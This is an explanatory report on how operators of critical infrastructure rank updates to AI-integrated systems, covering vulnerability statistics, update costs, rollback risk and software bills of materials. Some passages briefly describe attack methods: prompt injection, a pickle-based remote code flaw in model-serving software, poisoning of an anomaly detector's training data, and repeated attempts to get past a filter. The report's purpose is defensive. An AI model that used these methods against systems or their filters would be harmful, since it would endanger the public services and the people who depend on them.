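# Deciding which AI systems in critical infrastructure to update first

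## Why operators cannot update every AI system at once

Critical infrastructure is the services a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, water, health care, transport and finance. Operators, the companies and public bodies that run these services, now use artificial intelligence for many tasks. An *AI-integrated system* is a service or machine in which a trained model informs or makes decisions, together with the software, data and controls around it. Like all software, these systems have flaws, many of which are found only after the system is in use. An *update* is any change that removes a flaw: a software patch, a new version of the model, a retrained model, or a changed prompt, filter or permission.

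Updates require staff and testing, and often a pause in the service. An operator with dozens of systems seldom has enough staff, testing capacity or allowable downtime to install every waiting update. *Triage* means sorting these updates by urgency when capacity is short, as hospitals do with emergency patients.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives a simple fictional example from the electricity sector. A model uses an industrial generator's sensor and maintenance records to predict failures 30 days ahead, and staff then schedule the repair. The agencies warn that if the model is wrong, the company may replace equipment too early, which is a modest risk.

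The following examples from the other sectors are illustrations, not documented installations. A water company lets a model adjust the speed of its pumps as demand changes. A hospital uses one to sort incoming brain scans so that a radiologist looks first at those with a suspected bleed. A bank uses one to hold back payments that look fraudulent.

The generator model and the scan model advise people, while the pump model acts on equipment and the bank's model acts on accounts. CISA and its partners make much the same distinction between "passive" and "active" systems. Operators can put advice through the checks they already apply to any proposed change, but a fault in a model that directly influences control can escalate before anyone notices. The agencies therefore want operators to limit active control without a human in the loop. Active control already exists in some modern industrial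 controllers, which run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads.

The distinction between AI systems that advise and those that control is less firm in practice than on paper. The same agencies point out that staff who rely heavily on an AI system can miss safety information that the system missed. An advisory system whose output nobody checks is close to a controlling one, so an operator who ranks updates by the label "advisory" alone will rank some of them too low.

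### Flaws, patches and exploits

*Operational technology* (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Unlike an office IT failure, an OT failure can injure people or break machines.

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker can use, for instance to break into a computer. An *exploit* is a working method of using the flaw, often a short program, and a *patch* is a software change that removes the flaw. A publicly reported vulnerability normally receives a *CVE*, a uniquely numbered entry in the public list of known software vulnerabilities. Operators can look up the number and check whether they run the affected product.

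These terms all concern security, but AI-integrated systems also go wrong without an attacker. A *safety fault* causes harm by itself, whereas a *security flaw* does harm only if someone exploits it. For example, the illustrative pump model might misjudge the morning peak every day because it was trained on data from before a large housing estate was built. Engineers call this *drift*, a fall in accuracy as conditions move away from the data on which the model was trained. Some AI security flaws do not involve any error in the code. In a *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read.

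Safety faults have no public list comparable to the CVE list. CISA and its partners ask vendors to tell customers about signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to the usual vulnerability disclosures. The CVE list also omits some security flaws, including those in the throwaway applications that AI assistants now write, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Vulnerability statistics therefore measure only part of the work facing operators of AI-integrated systems, and probably understate it.

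### Discovery has outrun repair

CVE counts are only a partial measure, but they are already large. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. As late as June, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security teams, expected the year to end near 66,000.

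Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks most of the growth comes from people searching code with AI tools. Help Net Security notes that some of it comes from record-keeping, because VulnCheck and the software platform GitHub have both expanded their cataloguing and filled in old records.

Attackers use only about 1.4% of these flaws, a share that has stayed stable, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), and VulnCheck added 1,363 entries to its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities during the year. Triage can work mainly because this share is so small. If an operator could identify the flaws that attackers will use, most of the list could wait. But nobody can identify all of them on the day the flaws become public.

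Organisations are slow to fix even the flaws that attackers have already exploited, which CISA lists in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had 50% more of these vulnerabilities to patch than a year earlier, which partly explains both changes.

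The sample covers more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Qualys, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, contributed more than a billion repair records over four yearly editions. The 43-day figure presumably covers only completed fixes, because a flaw that is still open has no repair time yet. The typical wait is therefore likely to be longer. The figures also cover organisations and software in general rather than AI-integrated systems, so operators can use them only as a rough guide to those systems.

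Verizon's data end in November 2025, before the steepest part of the rise in discoveries. Repair was already slipping when the flood came.

Attackers, meanwhile, have sped up, though estimates of how much differ. VulnCheck puts the median delay between a vulnerability's publication and its first exploitation at 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. In Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), an adviser at Recorded Future, another security company, gave an average of 72 hours for 2025 and 24 hours for 2026. The two companies cannot be measuring the same thing, because if half the delays last 80 days or more, the average must be at least 40 days. They must be looking at different flaws or counting from different points, so the only safe conclusion is that the delay is shrinking by both measures.

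The time between a vulnerability's publication and the first attempt to exploit it can be very short in individual cases. VulnCheck published 14 vulnerabilities in the XWEB EVO, a box that supermarkets use to control their refrigeration, and saw the first attempt to exploit one of them an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US national vulnerability database. French investigators had found controllers from the same XWEB family among the equipment that saboteurs compromised when they attacked the refrigeration of some 700 supermarkets, but VulnCheck attributes the attempts it saw to unrelated opportunists. The manufacturer stopped issuing patches for the boxes in March, Clubic reports, so their owners have no update to install. They can only shield the boxes from the internet and plan to replace them.

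### The "patch wave" warning

On 1 May 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. In it, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a rush of updates across everything they run. He argued that skilled people with AI tools can now find and exploit old weaknesses quickly and in bulk. These weaknesses come from *technical debt*, the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. Whitehouse therefore expected a "forced correction", in which suppliers of every kind of software have to repair decades of neglect in a short time.

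This forecast has held up well on volume. Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed more than a thousand in November and even more in October.

Sources disagree on whether the urgent part of the work has grown as well. FIRST argued in June that it had not, because the burden on teams that patch live systems stays about level once they exclude flaws that attackers neither use nor are likely to use soon. In July the government's KEV catalog still showed no rise in exploited vulnerabilities, and Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro told reporters that the numbers did not support the "doom and gloom prophets". But if attackers exploit 1.4% of the flaws in both years, the number of exploited flaws rises from roughly 670 for 2025 to 1,400 for 2026 so far. VulnCheck's figures thus point to a doubling that the KEV catalog did not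 show by July. Either way, operators have to read twice as many notices to find the ones that matter, and FIRST regards human capacity as the bottleneck.

The NCSC's advice gives a rough order of work, which Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* describes most fully. Organisations that cannot update everything should start with systems that face the public internet, then move to critical security systems. They should turn on automatic updates where the supplier offers ones that do not interrupt service. For the rest, the NCSC points to risk-based ranking methods and accepts that faster patching will cause some disruption.

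That last concession costs an online shop much less than it costs a power grid.

### Why grids and hospitals can rarely stop

A *maintenance window* is a period that an operator sets aside for work on a system, during which the service stops, runs at reduced capacity or relies on a backup. Operators of continuous services have far fewer of these windows than the many businesses that can schedule one on any Sunday night.

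Electricity generation has to match consumption from moment to moment, so a grid's control room cannot close for an evening. Engineers can take one generator or control server out of use while others carry the load, but only when there is spare capacity, and a cold week or a breakdown elsewhere can force them to cancel. A hospital's emergency department and intensive care unit work through the night, when fewer staff are available to do the software's work by hand. Water companies have a little more flexibility because a full reservoir can supply customers for some hours without pumping. In finance, stock exchanges close each evening, but card payments continue around the clock.

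In October 2026, two critical flaws came to light in PHP, software that runs behind a large part of the world's websites. The NCSC told organisations that could not fix them at once to consider taking the affected systems offline, according to LBC's *Websites across whole internet may go dark*. That is sound advice for most websites, though they lose business while offline. But taking the system that balances a power grid offline would cause the harm an attacker would hope to cause.

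AI-integrated systems have an advantage if they have a working fallback, because engineers can switch the model off for an update while the pumps keep running. CISA and its partners advise operators to make sure that any process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. The fallback works only if people still know how to use it, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes manual skills. The agencies also want systems tested on separate equipment before they go into production, which takes up engineers' time well before the maintenance window opens.

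Old equipment may also be hard to patch or unable to run modern protections. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC's annual review in November drew attention to old systems in the energy sector that were not designed to connect to the internet.

People in the industry disagree about what prevents operators from updating everything at once. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, wrote in the trade magazine POWER that almost no one has the budget or bandwidth to do it. Andy Nick of Tanium, a company whose business gains from faster patching, argued in Federal News Network that the delay, at least in US federal agencies, comes from approval rather than budgets or headcount. He said the officials who must sign off on a patch lack the data to approve it with confidence. Nick may well be right about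 offices, but on a grid or a hospital ward, part of the approval time is spent checking that an update won't stop the service. Better data would shorten the delay, but operators would still need to make those checks.

### The choice that remains

Few published methods address how to choose which AI systems in critical infrastructure to update first. CISA and its partners tell operators to include AI in their existing vulnerability management, but don't say in what order to install updates. CISA's June 2026 directive on update deadlines, BOD 26-04, does rank vulnerabilities by risk, but it applies to US federal agencies and covers all kinds of software.

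An invented case shows why the order is hard to settle. A regional electricity company has one night's maintenance window next week and three updates waiting:

- The software that runs its generator-maintenance model has a vulnerability with the highest severity rating, on a machine with no connection to the internet.
- Its customer-service chatbot has a milder flaw, but anyone can reach the chatbot and attackers are already exploiting that flaw elsewhere.
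- A model that adjusts voltage on part of the network has no known security flaw. Since a solar farm opened nearby, it has drifted towards settings that could damage equipment.

The generator software comes first if the company ranks systems by severity, the chatbot if it ranks them by likelihood of attack, and the voltage model if it ranks them by physical harm. Considering effort could change the order again, because the chatbot's patch might take an hour and retraining the voltage model several weeks. The order also depends on which updates can safely wait. If engineers can return voltage control to the older automation tonight, the voltage model may no longer be the most urgent update, even though it ranks first for physical harm. The company needs to decide which of these considerations count, how to measure each, and which should prevail when they conflict.

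## What an AI update involves and what it costs

The electricity company's three waiting updates require different kinds of work. The generator software and the chatbot need patches, much like any other program. The voltage model has no faulty code to patch, so engineers have to retrain it on data that include the new solar farm. Where the flaw is in the system mostly determines how many hours each update takes and whether anyone can undo it.

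### Five parts that need different updates

*Serving software* loads a model and answers requests to it. The *weights* are the numbers the model learned in training, stored in files that can be very large. The *training data* are the records it learned from. *Prompts* are standing instructions to a language model. *Filters* check the inputs or outputs of any kind of model, for example by keeping pump speed between two limits. *Tool permissions* set what the system may do in other software, such as send a payment.

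| Part | What can go wrong | Fix | Who can apply it | Test | Way back | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | An attacker can run code on the server | Install a fixed version | The operator, or the vendor that hosts the model | Compare answers and speed with the old version | Reinstall the old version, flaw included | Hours to days |
| Weights | The model gives wrong or unsafe answers | Replace or retrain the model | The developer, or an operator that trains its own | Regression tests and safety validation | Reload the old weights, if the operator has them | Weeks to months |
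| Training data | Records are wrong, outdated or planted | Clean the data, then retrain | Whoever holds the data and the retraining pipeline | Check the data, then test the new model | Restore saved data and old weights | Weeks to months |
| Prompts and filters | Attacks get through, or the filter stops harmless requests | Edit the text or the rule | Usually the operator | Replay past requests and known attacks | Restore the old text | Minutes to days |
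| Tool permissions | The model can take actions its job does not require | Narrow or withdraw the permission | The operator | Try normal tasks and forbidden ones | Restore the permission | Minutes to hours |

The *retraining pipeline* in the table is the process of collecting data and then training, testing and releasing a new model version. The times are planning estimates, not measurements. Researchers have timed some of these jobs for language models, but nobody appears to have published comparable figures for the smaller models that forecast demand or adjust pumps.

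### Patching the serving software

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes a typical flaw. Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for running language models, accepted messages over the network without checking who sent them. It then unpacked them with pickle, a Python module that can run code hidden in a message. Anyone who could reach that connection could take over the server. Meta's patch replaced pickle with a format that carries only data.

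An operator who receives such a patch first builds a new package from the fixed version and all the libraries it needs. The package then has to match the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, their drivers and the format of the model file, and mismatches are a common cause of failure. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs in five serving programs and traced 29% of the causes to incompatible hardware platforms, versions or libraries. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined failures reported by users of open-source models and found that incompatibility was the largest group of causes, with 229 cases. Both counts include only problems that had already occurred, so neither measures how likely a particular patch is to fail.

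A patch can also be a large change. The developers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, dealt with their version of the pickle flaw by moving users from the old engine to a new one, so an operator that installs this fix is in effect testing a different program.

Testing has to cover more than whether the server starts. In the sample of 929 bugs, over 35% caused problems other than a crash, such as garbled text, missing features or slow replies. Eight bugs produced model files that looked complete but were wrong, and gave no warning. Engineers therefore need to send the old and new versions the same requests and compare the answers.

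The last step is the restart, for which good measurements exist. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) timed language models from launch until they could answer. This took about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) reports a start-up time of 20 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights, but this excludes the time to start the surrounding container, and the model file was already in memory. It also reports that start-up time differed more than fourfold between versions of vLLM, so a patch can make the next restart slower or faster.

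An operator with several copies of a model can restart them one at a time. With four copies of a 70-billion-weight model, this takes about 11 minutes, and three copies stay available throughout. With only one copy, the service stops for nearly three minutes if the new version works the first time. Rebuilding and testing surely take engineers longer than the restart, but those hours remain unmeasured.

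### One library in many systems

A patch often benefits more than one of an operator's systems. In *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, Majidi, Morovati and colleagues (2026) surveyed public software projects that use any of five serving frameworks. vLLM was the most widely adopted, and few projects combined it with another framework. If eight systems run on vLLM, the operator's engineers can rebuild it once and then test each system. If the rebuild takes six hours and each test takes two, the work takes 22 hours, compared with 64 if eight teams each do their own rebuild and test.

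Shared code can also multiply the work. Oligo Security found nearly the same pickle flaw in vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server, because developers had copied code between projects. Each project needed its own fix, and the fixes for Llama Stack, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Max Server arrived between October 2024 and June 2025. When Oligo published its account, SGLang's fix was incomplete and Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve had none. An operator that runs three of these programs has to schedule three updates to fix one copied mistake.

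Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined shared code in 52 open-source language models. The models' code imports 482 Python packages in total, for which a database kept by the security company Snyk listed 890 vulnerabilities. Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, accounted for 632 of these, or 71%. Of the 33 models with files that specify package versions, 25 allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability.

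That last figure is best read as an upper limit on the danger. A project that accepts a range of versions counts as vulnerable if any version in the range is, even when the installer would pick a safe one. The researchers also acknowledge that the flawed function may never run. Their figures on repair are more useful for planning. Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted any change that dealt with a vulnerability. The team confirmed 100 such changes, of which 79 moved to a newer package version, and most replaced a single line. Half of the version changes came within 11 days of the safe version's release, though the slowest took 502 days. The delay evidently doesn't come from writing the fix. The 11-day figure covers only projects that did update, not the majority that never recorded a fix.

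A fix can be published and still reach few of the systems that need it. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the public internet almost every day for a year for servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own computer. They found 152,137 addresses. For the five vulnerabilities they tracked, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running a version older than the fix upgraded in place. The population became safer mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. The true upgrade rate is probably higher, because a server that changes its address counts as one that left. People who leave such a server open to the whole internet are also unlikely to handle updates the way a power company's staff would.

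### Replacing a model version

Engineers who replace a model keep the software around it and load different weights. No one can read the difference between two sets of weights the way they would read a changed line of code, so the engineers have to find it by testing.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which makes customer-service software, replaced the model behind a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team began with models that had passed internal checks on privacy, bias, cost and regional availability. It dropped two that could not keep to the required output format, then compared the rest with the old model on correct answers, refusals to answer, speed and style. Three people first judged a sample of answers by hand so that the team could trust the automatic scoring. The team rejected Claude 3.5 Sonnet because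 it replied too slowly, although it answered more questions correctly than the old model. Verint goes through this process about once a year for every product built on a retiring model.

These comparisons are called *regression tests*, because they check for things the old version did correctly and the new one does not. An average score is a poor substitute because it can rise even when the new version does worse on some questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked each of three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times per question, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5.5 had a higher average than GPT-5.4 on all three tests in the study, yet it was reliably worse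 on between 5.0% and 8.3% of the questions. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still make mistakes, so losses on routine work would probably be smaller, but an operator can't assume that they will fall on unimportant cases.

After the next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on a test of following instructions fell by 3.9 points. When Xu and Wu marked the same answers with some tolerance for formatting, the drop was only 0.04 points. A program expecting an exact format would have started to reject some replies, even though a person reading them would hardly have noticed a change.

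Filters can fail for a similar reason. Suppose the illustrative bank holds any payment that its fraud model scores above 0.8. A new model may rank payments more accurately but give most frauds a score of 0.7, so the old threshold would let them through. Engineers have to test the new model together with its prompts, filters and thresholds, and often adjust those in the same update.

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) shows how prompts tuned to one model can fail on the next. Their company, Tursio, sells a search tool that turns questions into database queries. With unchanged prompts, the tool passed 100% of its tests on the original model, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Rewriting the prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. To prepare for later model changes, Tursio drew 110 test questions from real use of the tool, and people still had to check them by hand.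 Heavier testing takes longer, and Xu and Wu needed two weeks to collect their 135,000 replies.

A model that acts on equipment could flood a street or damage a transformer, which neither company's product can do. Updating it therefore also requires renewed *safety validation*, showing again that the whole system stays within safe limits, even when sensors fail or the model gives absurd advice. No published figure shows how long this takes in a power station or waterworks. In some sectors, a regulator must also approve the changed model.

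The operator then releases the new model in stages. For some weeks the new model might receive live data while the old one keeps control, and engineers study where the two models' outputs differ. Next it takes over one pumping station, and later the others. Extra staff cannot shorten this much, because engineers have to wait for a heavy storm to see how the model handles one, so an operator should record elapsed time separately from staff hours.

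Rolling back an update can introduce errors, even if the operator has kept the old weights. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge whether a document answers a search query. It reports that returning to the older version after a successful upgrade could lose substantially more correct judgements than the upgrade had lost. If staff have come to rely on what the new model does well, a rollback is another change that needs testing.

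### When a vendor hosts the model

Many organisations rent a language model and reach it over the internet. The vendor patches the serving software, but it also decides when to retire a version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Customers can usually ask for a dated version, which stays the same until the vendor retires it. If they use a general model name instead, the vendor may switch them to a newer version without any action on their part. Customers cannot return to a retired version because they never had the weights.

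In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these moves came after the shutdown date. Notice made a large difference. When OpenAI gave a year's warning for one service, 13% of moves were late, compared with 89% for Anthropic models with 60 to 114 days' warning. Reviewers classed only 40% of a sample of late moves as repairs to a live product, so a late move did not always mean that a product had broken. Public GitHub projects also include many hobby projects. An operator with formal change control should do better, though 60 days is not long to choose a new model, test it and repeat the safety validation.

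The effort varied with how deeply the application depended on the model. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of six new lines of code. Those with a *fine-tuned* model, which the customer had trained further for its own purpose, needed 693, because the extra training did not carry over to the replacement. These counts leave out testing, so the gap in total effort could be larger or smaller.

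About 8% of the genuine moves that reviewers checked involved a silent failure, in which the application hid the error and carried on. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If the illustrative hospital's system failed in the same way, it would mark every scan as showing no bleed. The failure could go unnoticed for hours, and patients could die. A coming retirement therefore belongs in the queue of updates even when the model has no flaw, because missing the fixed date can cause an outage or, worse, a silent failure.

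### Retraining after contaminated data

Consider a water company with an *anomaly detector*, a model that learns what normal sensor readings look like and raises an alarm when they change. Engineers discover that an intruder was already altering readings during one of the months used for training. The detector has learned to treat those readings as normal. The repair has five steps:

1. Find the bad records, by comparing the sensor history with maintenance logs and independent instruments.
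2. Remove or correct them, and keep a copy of the original data for the investigation.
3. Train the model again on what remains.
4. Test it on normal days, on known faults and on the intruder's own readings, which should now raise an alarm.
5. Release it in stages, as with any new model version.

The first step is the hardest to plan. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that researchers have studied corrupted training data in these detectors much less than attempts to evade a trained detector. Most of the research on corrupted data concerns detectors that keep learning while in use. Engineers therefore have little evidence about how many bad records it takes to do damage, or when they can stop looking for them.

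Missing a few of the bad records can spoil the repair. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) tested methods of *machine unlearning*, which try to remove the influence of chosen records without retraining the model from scratch. If similar records stayed in the data, their influence stayed in the model, and even complete retraining could fail to remove it fully. For the water company, deleting the data from the month when engineers caught the intruder is not enough if the same tampering went unnoticed the month before.

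Complete retraining without the bad records is still the most dependable repair. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a study of models that summarise text, treats it as the best achievable recovery, though one that needs much more computing than the alternatives. One alternative, open only to operators who set up their models for it beforehand, is to divide the data into shards and train a separate part of the model on each. If all the bad records sit in one shard of ten, engineers repeat roughly a tenth of the training. Simple statistical models can be repaired with less computing than full retraining. The method in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) uses the old model, the records to be removed and a small sample of the rest, and its results come close to those of full retraining.

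The computing cost matters more for larger models. A detector for one waterworks might retrain overnight on a single machine, so there is little reason to take shortcuts, but searching the data and validating the result would take weeks. Few operators could retrain a large language model, so most have to wait for its developer. No one has published measurements of a corrective retraining at an infrastructure operator from first suspicion of a problem to release.

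The electricity company's drifting voltage model needs most of the same steps, but the first obstacle is that its data, though accurate, are out of date. The company may need months of new readings to show how the solar farm behaves in both winter and summer. In the meantime, it can perhaps retrain other models less often to free resources for this update. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that less frequent retraining saved computing time and did not harm accuracy. That result may not hold for power networks, but an operator could run the same comparison on its own forecasts.

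### Flaws that no update removes completely

A language model processes its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them, so prompt injection, which hides instructions in that material, has no complete fix. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can similarly make an image model misread it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that more than a decade of research on this image-model weakness has brought little progress.

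Sinha and colleagues compare unpatchable AI flaws with two older security problems. Spectre is a family of weaknesses in the design of modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks, is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In both cases the industry blocks particular attacks, makes new ones harder to carry out and puts several defences around the weak component. Sinha and colleagues want security teams to treat an unpatchable AI flaw as a class, and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. An operator that follows this advice would record an update as fixing only the attack it blocks, and would keep the class listed as open.

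A filter's success rate can be misleading because attackers can try repeatedly. If a filter stops 90% of injection attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A filter that stops 99% cuts this to about 10%, but after 100 attempts the chance is back to 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a good monitor would detect someone making 100 of them. Even so, the share of risk that a filter update removes depends on how often attackers can try.

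Once a bank withdraws its model's permission to release payments, no wording of an attack can make the model release one. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) has a category for flaws in which a language model chooses privileged actions in other software, and narrowing permissions removes the most risk for these flaws. The paper also assembled 116 repair cases and tested fixes by replaying fixed attacks, so that the model's randomness would not affect the results. This is a sensible way to compare fixes, but a passed replay shows an operator only that the recorded attacks fail, and a reworded one may still succeed.

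Patches to ordinary code can also be partial. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists incomplete fixes in well-known Python libraries, including one in PyYAML that still allowed attackers to run malicious code and needed a second CVE. Operators should record a system as patched only after someone has tried the attack again.

### Weighing the harm an update can do

Every update is also a chance to break something that works. Engineers can set the two risks side by side in a simple formula:

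*net benefit = s × R − p × H*

Here *R* is the loss the operator expects from the flaw over some period, *s* is the share of that loss the update removes, *p* is the chance that the update goes wrong, and *H* is the harm if it does.

Suppose a patch for a pumping station would remove 90% of the expected cost of a flaw, which is $20,000 over the next four weeks. The patch also has a 2% chance of stopping the pumps, which would cost $500,000. Installing it today is worth $18,000 − $10,000 = $8,000. A week of testing would cut the chance of failure to 0.5%, but the patch would then protect the station for only three of the four weeks. That option is worth $13,500 − $2,500 = $11,000, so the company should test first.

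If attackers start to exploit the flaw and the expected cost rises to $80,000, installing today is worth $62,000 and testing first is worth $51,500. The two options are worth the same at an expected cost of about $33,000. The weak point in this calculation is *p*, which few operators have the records to estimate. They could start by counting how many of their past updates they had to reverse.

Combining several updates in one maintenance window reduces downtime but makes failures harder to trace. If engineers patch the serving software and replace the model on the same night, and the answers get worse, they won't know which change to reverse. If the window is long enough, they can install one, test it, and then install the other.

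### What to record for each update

For its ranking, the electricity company needs five facts about each waiting update: staff hours, computing power, outage, reversibility and the share of risk the update removes. With invented figures, its list might look like this:

| Update | Staff hours | Computing power | Outage | Way back | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator software patch | 12 | Very little | 5 minutes without advice on repairs | Reinstall the old version; the flaw returns | Nearly all of this flaw |
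| Chatbot patch | 1 | Very little | 2 minutes for customers | Reinstall the old version; the flaw returns | Nearly all of this flaw, none of the risk from hidden instructions |
| Voltage model retraining | 150, over several weeks | One machine overnight | One night on older automation | Reload the old model; the drift returns | Most of it, until the network changes again |

The estimate of staff hours should list who will do the work as well as how long it will take, because 12 hours from the only engineer who understands the generator software may be harder to find than 150 from a larger team. The outage estimate should likewise list which functions will be unavailable. Five minutes without repair advice costs the company almost nothing, but five minutes without any voltage control could damage equipment, so the retraining entry assumes that the older automation will control voltage during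 the outage.

The company can also use the list to rule out the voltage model for next week's maintenance window before ranking any updates, because retraining will take several weeks. That leaves only the two patches to consider for the window. The company can begin collecting data for the retraining today.

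## Finding affected systems and judging how likely an attack is

The electricity company's list starts from three updates that it already knows it needs. To identify such updates, the company has to check, whenever a supplier announces a flaw, whether it runs the affected software, in which systems and in which version. It then has to judge how soon anyone is likely to attack those systems, since most flaws are never exploited.

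### Knowing what is installed

An *asset inventory* is an operator's record of its equipment and software. It lists what runs on each machine, in which version, and who looks after it. An AI-integrated system needs a longer entry, which should give the current version of each part that might need an update, from the serving software to the tool permissions. The entry should also record who hosts the model, what the system can do without a person's approval, and whether the system is reachable from the internet.

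Affected systems are hardest to find when the flawed software is built into another product. Suppose researchers report a flaw in vLLM, and an electricity company uses a generator-maintenance product that contains it. A search of the company's purchase records for vLLM would find nothing, because the supplier sold the product under another name.

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components, is meant to close this gap. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA wrote with 17 partners, calls for each component's name, version, producer and identifier, along with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The list should also include the components of those components, and suppliers should issue a new list with every release. If a supplier leaves out a detail, it should state whether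 the detail is unknown or withheld. If the supplier follows all this, the company can search the list for vLLM and safely ignore the notice if the search finds nothing.

A matching product may not be vulnerable, because it may contain a flawed library but never run the flawed part. Suppliers can report this in a *VEX* (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, which gives a product's status for a particular vulnerability. An operator that trusts the supplier's analysis then doesn't have to investigate the match itself.

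These minimum elements apply to AI software but add no fields for models or data. They also let suppliers leave out files that are not code, which could reasonably include weights and training data. A company's SBOM for its voltage-control product could therefore be complete without listing the model that controls the voltage.

### Extending the list to models and data

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the current official minimum elements for AI on 12 May. They add to the general SBOM and fall into seven clusters. The last column below illustrates how an operator might use each one.

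| Cluster | What it records | Possible use in triage |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the list, when and with which tool | Check whether the list is older than the installed system |
| System-level properties | Components, version, data flows and intended use | Find every system that relies on a particular outside service |
| Models | Name, version, producer, hash, training method and parent model | Find every system that uses a faulty model or a descendant of it |
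| Dataset properties | Origin, content, sensitivity and hash | Find every model that learned from contaminated records |
| Infrastructure | Libraries, frameworks, firmware and hardware needed to run the system | Match a CVE to the serving software |
| Security properties | Existing safeguards, certifications and a link to known vulnerabilities | See what already limits the flaw |
| Key performance indicators | Robustness tests, uptime and response times | Compare a new version with the old one |

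The most useful addition is probably a record of each model's parent. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, and a fault in the parent can pass to descendants that have different names. If a developer withdraws the parent model, an operator with this record can find its descendants in minutes instead of having to telephone every supplier.

The working group considered a field for the system's autonomy, meaning how far it makes decisions by itself, and accepted that this could help people assess the damage from a compromise. It left the field out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules instead. The omission matters a great deal for critical infrastructure, where a model might only advise an engineer or might operate a valve directly. Operators will have to record this information themselves.

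The elements are voluntary. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's SBOM work until July 2025, told Infosecurity Magazine that he liked many of the clusters but that many were "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). For example, two suppliers could honestly fill in the robustness field using different tests, leaving the operator with figures it cannot compare. Names, versions and hashes do not have this problem, so an operator negotiating with a reluctant supplier should ask for those first.

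Hosted services are harder to document. As CISA and its partners acknowledge, suppliers change cloud software so often that a new list for each change could overwhelm both suppliers and operators. The operator's software could instead fetch a current snapshot from the supplier automatically. If the vendor offers dated model versions, the operator could also use one and record its date.

### Flaws that never get a number

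An accurate inventory helps only if someone publishes flaws in a form that operators can match against it. CVE records do this for ordinary software by naming a product and its affected versions, but many AI flaws fit that format badly.

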